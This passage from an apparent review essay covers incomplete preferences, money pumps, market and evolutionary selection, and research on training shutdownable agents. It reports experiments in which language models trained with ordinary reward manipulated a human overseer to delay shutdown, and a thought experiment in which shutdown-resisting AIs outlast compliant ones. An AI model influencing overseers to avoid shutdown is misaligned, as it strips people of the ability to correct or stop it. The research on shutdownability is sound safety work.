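Even a designer who wants to protect the agent from losses may be unable to do so by completing its preferences. In Thornley's example, the agent will face one of two money pumps, both of which begin with a choice between A and B. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so an agent that chooses A misses an extra dollar. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of the beach plus a dollar (B+), so an agent that chooses B misses the extra dollar.

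Suppose the two pumps are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p. Its chance of a dominated outcome, meaning one that is worse than another it could have had, is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can make the agent always choose A, always choose B or flip a coin, and the chance is still one half.

But the designer may still have a reason to step in, because counting dominated outcomes can miss an improvement. If the agent flips a coin at both choices, it gets A three times in eight, B three times in eight, and A+ and B+ one time in eight each. If the designer makes it always take the extra dollar at the second choice, it gets each of the four a quarter of the time. Every subagent that values the extra dollar on both vacations prefers this, although the chance of a dominated outcome is still one half. The agent now reliably chooses A+ over B and B+ over A, as it would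 if it were indifferent between A and B. So the designer has a reason other than avoiding domination to replace the gap with indifference.

Now suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of facing the pump where choosing A leads to a dominated outcome, and a 0.4 chance of facing the one where choosing B does. If it always chooses B, its chance of a dominated outcome falls to 0.4. The designer can't lower that chance further unless the agent can tell which pump it is in, and an agent that can tell and plans ahead can avoid a dominated outcome in both pumps without completing its preferences.

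Always choosing B also changes which vacations the agent gets, even if it always takes the extra dollar when it can.

| First choice | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always choose B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Compared with flipping a coin, always choosing B leaves the chance of skiing unchanged, but it adds a dollar to 30% of vacations and takes a dollar from 20% of them. If each subagent values a dollar as much on one vacation as on the other, each gains ten cents on average. But if one subagent cares about money only at the beach, that subagent is worse off, so the agent doesn't prefer always choosing B.

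Thornley adds that making dominated outcomes as rare as possible isn't always best, even for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose an agent that only wants money can hand over $10 for a 60% chance of getting $11 back and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Refusing leaves it worse off than it could have been 60% of the time and accepting only 40% of the time, but accepting loses $3.40 on average. Thornley suggests that the argument has more to do with the value of committing a short-sighted agent in advance than with incomplete preferences. Which commitment is best depends on the trades the designer expects.

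### Rewarding random choice

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. An ordinary reward is a single number, so it ranks every result against every other, and we might expect it to remove gaps in the agent's preferences even if the agent never faces a money pump. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a different reward could create gaps instead.

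They trained simple agents on a coin-collecting grid like the one in Thorstad's example. In their main version, an agent could collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delayed shutdown and collect a coin worth 3 in a long one. Agents that earned the value of each coin learned to press the button almost every time. Under the new reward, each agent played the same grid many times, and collecting a coin earned

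λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The first part of the formula penalizes repetition. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent has chosen ten long runs in a row, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.59 for another long run and by 1.69 for a short one. The agent can't alternate between the two because it doesn't know which round it is in or what it chose before. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

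Agents received two scores, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how random the agent's choice of length is, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an even split between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained the networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

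| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.199 | 0.9945 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Neural networks, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Neural networks, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the ordinary reward, the language model chose the long run in all 1,000 tests. With the new reward, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. The new reward also led the neural networks to collect a larger share of the coins on unfamiliar grids, but a smaller share on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from learning the training grids too closely.

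These usefulness scores don't count the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax.

Outside a grid, designers may not know m, the most an agent could have achieved. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained simple agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other offered a coin whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. An agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time scores 0.5, so the agents still chose randomly when the rewards were very unequal, but not necessarily with equal probabilities. Thornley and colleagues suggest a lower λ for larger inequalities.

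Cullen and colleagues also tested Thornley's hope that choosing randomly between run lengths would make agents unwilling to give anything up to influence shutdown. They gave their language models 100 prompts that offered a way to make a longer run more likely by influencing a human overseer. Models trained with the ordinary reward did this 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with the new one. The drop is large, but there were only two options, so a model that had merely learned to choose at random would have scored about 50%.

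A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each run length. Before training with the new reward, Qwen influenced shutdown with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23, whereas random choice alone would have moved both towards 0.5.

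An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never accept this loss, so a probability of 0.30 is still far from the goal. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the option altogether. Qwen did better. It favoured influencing shutdown in that case and was close to indifferent when doing so involved no loss.

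Designers would also need the gaps in an agent's preferences to last. Thornley has considered training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but wouldn't want to rely on it.

### How a reward can complete people's preferences

Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people usually have to pick one of the answers, even if they can't compare them. They prove that such a person will look irrational to a system learning from their choices, because the person may choose differently when they see the same pair again.

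The vacation example shows how training can turn a gap into a preference. Suppose people always choose A+ over A, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. A reward model gives each option one score and usually uses a logistic formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that people will choose one option over the other. If the model is trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit puts B's score halfway between those of A and A+. The model then predicts that people will choose A+ over B 68% of the time and A+ over A only 82% of the time. A language model that learns to maximize this score has a reason to choose A+ over B, although the people who supplied the data had no preference between them.

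A designer can therefore complete an agent's preferences without meaning to. Nobody has to predict a money pump or decide how much weight each subagent should get.

### Larger models and more decisive answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' preferences seem to become more complete as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and required 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

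Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more consistently chose the same outcome when the order of the options changed. They treat this decisiveness as a sign of completeness, though they add that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. They also found that preference cycles became rarer as models grew, with a probability below 1% in the largest models, and that utility functions predicted larger models' choices better.

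Newer models give similarly orderly answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four topics: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But a model that gives orderly answers may not act on those preferences elsewhere. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect.

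In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned whether models' preferences are as coherent as they look. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that chooses one version over another outcome should also choose any better version over that outcome.

Models identified the better of two versions with an average accuracy of 97.3%. But when Ajayi and colleagues compared all seven versions with the same outside outcome, their choices followed the right order only 59.5% of the time on average. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. The smallest, middle and largest GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5.

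Training after the initial text-prediction stage may matter more than size. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% before this training, and the finished model scored 79.5% without reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because Ajayi and colleagues read the earlier model's probabilities directly instead of collecting its answers.

### Whether a forced choice can reveal a gap

Petersen's doubts about inferring preferences from choices apply to these tests too. A single forced choice can't reveal a preference gap, and repeating the question helps only a little. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models lacked a clear preference, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference, but a model with a preference gap could give the same answers.

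The fitted utility function can also hide a gap, because it gives each outcome an average utility and a spread, which is how much that utility varies between answers. Suppose A has an average of 0, A+ has an average of 1, and both have a spread of 0.2, while B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 10. The model then predicts that A+ will be chosen over A more than 99.9% of the time but over B only 52% of the time, and that A will be chosen over B 48% of the time. A vacationer who flips a coin inside the gap would make almost exactly these choices, so a good fit is compatible with incomplete preferences.

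The seven versions in *Incoherent Values?* are a better test for gaps, because small improvements can distinguish a gap from indifference. Ajayi and colleagues describe a model as intransitive if it chooses A over B and A+ over A, but B over A+. An agent with a gap could make the same choices without cyclic preferences, since it may choose either way between B and each of the others. The scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, where the models' training texts contain disagreement about values, and highest for questions about life and species. Gaps would explain this pattern, but so would sensitivity to small changes in wording.

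The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time. A model that gave one option a 51% probability and the other 49% would choose the first every time and so look certain.

Another approach is to let models decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, these made up 48.2% to 100% of the answers. Forced choices would have turned all of them into preferences. For one large Llama model, leaving out the comparisons it had answered this way raised the correlation between its stated values and its choices in detailed dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

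An answer of "depends" might only mean that the question is too vague, since truthfulness could matter more in one case and privacy in another. But the dilemmas are more detailed, and many models gave neutral answers to those too. Neither kind of answer shows a gap in a model's preferences, because Mahajan and colleagues didn't check whether slightly improving one option would have settled the choice.

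Models may also fail to notice a gap even when they can report one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the lists left unranked. In one test, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that the lists settled. The researchers supplied these preferences, so the test doesn't measure the models' own, but it shows that a model can complete a ranking while reasoning about it.

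The coin prompts that Cullen and colleagues used come closer to a direct test. The best coin in the long run was worth 1 to 25 more than the best coin in the short run, yet the retrained Llama model split its choices between the two runs almost evenly. It also never took the smaller coin in a long run when it could take the larger one. An indifferent model would have chosen the run with the better coin, so this model has a gap by Thornley's behavioural definition. Researchers could run the same kind of test on ordinary models by sampling their answers many times and checking whether an even split persists when one option is slightly improved.

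## Whether markets and evolution eliminate agents with gaps

Agents with preference gaps could disappear even if none of them ever filled a gap. If they pass up gains that their rivals take, the rivals may grow or multiply faster, until few agents with gaps are left. Economists have long made this kind of argument about firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) quotes Armen Alchian's 1950 remark that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". On this view, a firm that makes money survives, whatever reasoning led to its profits.

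Applied to gaps, the argument needs three premises:

1. Gaps make agents forgo gains.
2. Those gains are in the currency that selection rewards, such as money, offspring or copies.
3. Rivals with complete preferences do better in that currency.

Any of these conditions can fail. A vacationer who misses out on a better view from the hotel forgoes a gain but doesn't become poorer. Rivals with complete preferences may also waste money in other ways. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Similarly, an agent with gaps in its preferences only has to keep up with the rivals it meets.

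### A bet on a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and in each round anyone can bet any share of their wealth on it at even money. One agent thinks only that the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65, and it prefers one option to another only if that option is better in expectation at every probability in that range. A dollar bet on heads loses ten cents on average if the probability is 0.45 and gains thirty if it is 0.65. A dollar bet on tails gains ten cents at 0.45 and loses thirty at 0.65. The agent therefore has a gap between betting and not betting, and under the veto rule it never bets.

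An agent that stakes a share f of its wealth on heads in every round has an average growth rate, in the logarithm of its wealth, of

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

| Policy | Growth per round | What $1 becomes after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to bet | 0 | $1.00 |
| Stake 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 |
| Stake 50% | −0.034 | $0.03 |
| Stake everything | Ruin at the first tails | $0 |

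The best policy is to stake 20%, which follows a formula that John Kelly published in 1956. After about 340 rounds, an agent that does this will typically be a thousand times richer than the one that declines. So the gap does make the agent forgo monetary gains.

But complete preferences don't guarantee a good policy. An agent that maximizes expected wealth has complete preferences, and it bets everything in every round because each dollar it bets gains twenty cents on average. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

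Filling the gap can also make the undecided agent poorer. Suppose it settles on one probability for heads and bets to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it settles on 0.55, it stakes 10% of its wealth on heads, and its log wealth grows by 0.015 per round on average. If it settles on 0.45, it stakes 10% on tails, and its log wealth shrinks by 0.025 per round on average, so it would have done better to keep the gap and decline to bet.

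The agent could also bet without filling the gap in its preferences. Its preferences permit it to stake 20%, because no other stake looks better at every probability in its range. If it staked 20% out of habit, it would grow as fast as its best rival. Selection here favors a betting policy, which agents can follow with or without gaps.

The gap might also close as the agent watches the coin. Suppose it treats the bottom of its range as if it came from seeing nine heads in twenty earlier tosses, and the top as if it came from seeing thirteen in twenty. After twenty more tosses, twelve of them heads, the range runs from 0.525 to 0.625. Every probability in the range now favours heads, so the agent starts to bet. A rival that knew the odds from the start would still pull ahead, as it would of a complete agent that had to learn them. Gaps that come from ignorance can close in this way, but watching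 coin tosses won't help the vacationer decide how much sun a given amount of snow is worth.

### Which traders survive in a market

In the coin example, the odds never change, and someone outside the example pays the winners. In a market, traders bet against each other, and their bets affect the odds. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) examine which traders survive in the long run and whose consumption shrinks toward zero.

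They found that if markets are complete, survival depends only on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are. (Markets are complete when people can trade on every possible event, which has nothing to do with complete preferences.) Traders give up consumption in futures they think won't happen in return for more in futures they think will. Over time, traders with accurate beliefs come to hold the claims that pay.

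In the simplest case, where the same random event repeats independently, each trader has a score of

ln(discount factor) − Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each result and q is the probability that the trader gives it. Traders disappear if someone else has a higher score. If a trader thinks the biased coin is fair, the mistake lowers their score by 0.020. Suppose this trader has a discount factor of 0.98, and a rival who knows the true odds has one of 0.95. Their scores are −0.040 and −0.051, so the patient trader drives out the accurate one.

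Attitudes to risk ruined some of the coin bettors, but they don't affect the score because the theorem assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds and that traders choose how much to save. According to Sandroni, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next period's wealth end up with everything. If nobody does this, the winners may not be the traders with the best predictions.

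The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, overoptimistic traders push the price of an asset so high that traders with accurate beliefs consume more now and save less. This is the right choice by their own standards, but it eventually drives them out of the market.

The survey describes a similar result for firms, by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of the dividends it pays never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that kept more in reserve would serve its owners less well but last longer.

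The survival theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley assume that every trader maximizes expected utility. The theorems predict which of these traders will outlast the others, but not how any of them would fare against a trader with incomplete preferences.

### Traders who assume the worst

Research on ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, comes closer to describing the undecided bettor. A max-min trader also has a range of probabilities, but judges each option by its lowest expected utility in that range. If the range is 0.45 to 0.65, this trader values a one-dollar bet on heads at minus ten cents and therefore also declines it.

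But the max-min trader strictly prefers to decline, and can rank any two options by their worst cases, so its preferences have no gap. The two agents act differently if they already hold the bet. The max-min trader would pay up to ten cents to get out of it, while the veto agent would keep it, because giving it up looks like a mistake at the top of the range.

Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, studied whether max-min traders survive alongside expected utility maximizers. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, summarize his result as showing that max-min traders disappear unless fully insured, even if the true probability lies in their range. For example, a trader whose income is higher after heads acts as though the probability of heads were 0.45. When the true probability is 0.6, this lowers their survival score by 0.045. If they had the same income after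 heads and tails, the range wouldn't matter. But everyone can be insured this way only if the economy's total income doesn't vary.

Guerdjikova and Sciubba point out that Condie's expected utility maximizers know the true odds, so they may be winning because they have better information. Assuming the worst is also an extreme response to ambiguity. They therefore give all traders the same correct information and study milder ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse trader still acts as though they had slightly wrong beliefs, but may also save more, which can make up for the mistakes.

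The published version, *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015), goes further by showing that when ambiguity is large and never goes away, ambiguity-averse traders are certain to survive if their aversion falls as they become better off and this makes them save enough. If the economy's total income also varies, these traders drive out expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs. Traders whose aversion stays constant or rises survive only when total income doesn't vary.

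These traders also have complete preferences, so the results concern a different departure from expected utility. They apply to agents with gaps only if those agents behave like these traders. Mandler notes that people who can't form a preference may choose the plan with the best worst case. They would then trade like Condie's investors and could expect the same outcome, but people who stuck to the status quo might trade differently.

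### Traders who leave some bets alone

Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study traders whose incomplete preferences work like the undecided bettor's. But they ask what prices and trades to expect in equilibrium, not which traders remain in the market after many rounds.

A small example suggests that traders with gaps could survive. Suppose three traders start with equal wealth, save at the same rate and bet only with each other. One knows that the probability of heads is 0.6, one thinks the coin is fair, and one has only a range of probabilities for heads, from 0.45 to 0.65. A claim that pays a dollar on heads will always cost between 50 and 60 cents. These prices are all within the third trader's range, so that trader never buys or sells a claim.

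The informed trader gradually wins almost all of the mistaken trader's money, and then has nobody left to bet against. The trader with the gap missed the chance to win some of that money before it ran out, but still has a third of the wealth. The agent that declined the biased coin kept falling further behind only because an outside party kept paying its rivals.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, prove related results about traders who can't bet on everything, perhaps because of regulation or because they don't know about some assets. All traders survive if they have the same correct beliefs, are equally patient, and any two differ only in that one can make finer bets than the other. They also all survive, whatever their beliefs and patience, if each can trade between two outcomes that nobody else can trade between, because traders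 can't lose income to rivals if they have no way to bet it against them.

In Guerdjikova and Quiggin's model, a trader who gains access to new bets will almost certainly disappear unless their beliefs about those bets are at least as accurate as those of the traders already making them. A gap that keeps an agent out of a market might protect it in the same way, and filling the gap with a bad guess would remove that protection. But this is only an analogy, because the traders in the model maximize expected utility within their constraints.

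### When exploiters have to compete

In the markets discussed so far, nobody deliberately exploits anyone. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) distinguishes two conclusions that economists draw from money pumps. One is that people with unusual preferences will go bankrupt and so won't matter much to the economy. The other is that the preferences that make pumping possible must be rare, because we rarely see people being pumped.

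Both conclusions assume that unusual preferences lead to losses in real markets. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that under certain conditions such preferences cause no losses. In Laibson's example, someone has 3 units of goods for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Each day, they give every later day half as much weight as the present one. On the first day they want to divide the later goods equally between the second and third days, but on the second day they want more for that day, and they don't foresee this change.

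| | One seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single seller can offer terms that barely satisfy the person in each trade and still leave them with less on every day. If sellers compete, they have to offer the market price, so the person trades half a unit one way, then back, and loses nothing.

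Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome. If the person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and predicts their own behaviour correctly, they still make trades that leave them with 3, 2 and 1. That is worse as judged from each of the three days, although nobody has money-pumped them.

Laibson and Yariv's theorem concerns preferences that change over time, not preferences with gaps. But by similar reasoning, competition between sellers gives the vacationer some protection. In the worsening pump, the first seller can't charge the dollar if a second one will exchange the beach voucher for the original ski voucher at no charge.

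This protection is weaker if trading costs something. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that with transaction costs, pumps are plausible only when people mispredict their own behaviour. But the coin-flipping vacationer can lose money even if they know exactly how they behave and nobody is trying to exploit them. If they can swap vouchers once a day for a ten-cent processing fee, and always flip a coin to decide, they will spend about $1.50 over thirty days. They could avoid this by making a plan on the first day and sticking to it.

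### Rivals with complete preferences

An agent with a sound planning rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had, so a rival with complete preferences can't money-pump it, even if the rival searches for agents to exploit. The worry about such rivals seems most serious for competing AI systems, which could test each other with large numbers of offers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends predicting how AI systems will behave by studying the mechanisms inside them, or the economic and evolutionary pressures on them, instead of assuming that they maximize expected utility.

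Planning protects an agent from losses by the agent's own standards, but selection may depend on different ones. Suppose ski vouchers sell for $1,000 and beach vouchers for $800. A rival offers to trade a beach voucher for the vacationer's ski voucher. The vacationer has no preference between the two, so they might accept, and the rival would gain $200.

But if the vacationer can also use the market, they can sell the ski voucher, buy a beach voucher and keep the $200. They prefer this to the beach voucher alone, so their planning rule forbids the direct swap. They would give away the $200 only if they couldn't reach the market or didn't know the prices. Someone who preferred the beach would also give it away in that position, so complete preferences don't solve the problem.

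Selection could put more pressure on the AI systems that Thornley proposes, because their gaps concern how long they run. In a population of 1,000 such AIs and 1,000 that resist shutdown, people might shut down 10% of the first group each period but manage to shut down only 5% of the second. After twenty periods, about 122 of the first group and 358 of the second would still be running.

Now suppose that people also detect and remove a tenth of the remaining resisters in every period. Only about 44 resisters are left after twenty periods, so the AIs with gaps do better. These rates are invented, but they illustrate that the result depends on whether people can remove systems that resist them. In the first case, the AIs with gaps do worse because they accept shutdown, not because they have gaps. An AI with complete preferences that wanted to stop whenever people asked would disappear just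 as quickly.

### Preferences in an evolving population

Evolution need not favour expected utility maximizers either. von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, models a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. The payoffs determine how well each type reproduces, but players choose according to their own preferences, which may not match the payoffs. Players can see each other's preferences. A population is stable if all its types do equally well and no small group of newcomers can do better.

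One of von Widekind's examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Because 10 is so high, a population's average payoff is highest when everyone cooperates with probability 2/3. It is then about 3.67, compared with 3 if everyone always cooperates.

Expected utility maximizers have trouble keeping to the 2/3 mixture. They randomize only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and then they are just as willing to use any other mixture, which a newcomer can exploit. A player who violates the independence axiom can strictly prefer the 2/3 mixture to both cooperating and defecting. When a two-player, two-action game calls for a mixture like this, a population limited to expected utility maximizers generally has no stable outcome, whereas von Widekind's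 wider population always has one. *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (von Widekind, 2008) includes a chapter called "Evolutionary Extinction of Expected Utility Preferences".

The 2005 model still requires complete and transitive preferences, so it is evidence against independence but doesn't support gaps. The model's result also depends on players seeing each other's preferences. If they couldn't, von Widekind expects that players whose preferences matched the payoffs would do best.

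*Adaptive Preferences (2024)* also finds that evolution can favour preferences that violate expected utility, including several kinds of ambiguity aversion. Which ones it favours depends on the hidden actions available to the agent. But these preferences, like von Widekind's, rank every pair of options.

Some environments might favour gaps directly. Suppose a species can nest on high or low ground. Wet years destroy all the low nests, dry years destroy all the high ones, and the two are equally likely. Each surviving nest produces three young that replace their parent. Animals that always nest on high ground average 1.5 young per year, but the first dry year wipes them out. If each animal instead chooses at random, about half the nests survive each year, and the population grows by about half.

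Indifferent animals could also choose at random, but a little extra food on the high ground would lead them all to nest there. Animals with a gap would still spread out, so selection would favour the gap over both indifference and a fixed preference for high ground. This advantage depends on the same weather affecting every nest. If each nest faced a separate risk, a large population that always nested high would grow just as fast. Complete preferences could also keep the animals spread out if the animals strictly preferred to randomize, as von Widekind's players do.

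### Gaps that never cost anything

Selection can't act on a gap that doesn't affect behaviour. Von Widekind notes that different preferences count as the same type for evolution if they lead to the same best responses. Someone who goes to the beach every year out of habit does as well as someone who prefers the beach, so selection won't replace one with the other.

A gap can affect behaviour without putting the agent at a disadvantage. For example, a company might have no preference between two products that turn out to be equally profitable. Such gaps could still disappear by chance. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies have gaps, and each company in the next generation copies one picked at random from the last. Eventually either all the companies will have gaps or none will, and there is a 30% chance that all of them will. The gaps are more likely to disappear than to spread to every company,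 but only because they started out rarer. If 70 companies had started with gaps, the chance that all of them would end up with gaps would be 70%.

Selection may favour leaving a gap open if closing it takes resources. Suppose filling the gap and keeping it filled costs an agent one cent per round, while leaving it open costs a dollar once in a thousand rounds, or a tenth of a cent per round on average. Agents that leave the gap open will do better. If they lost a dollar more often than once in a hundred rounds, agents that filled it would overtake them.
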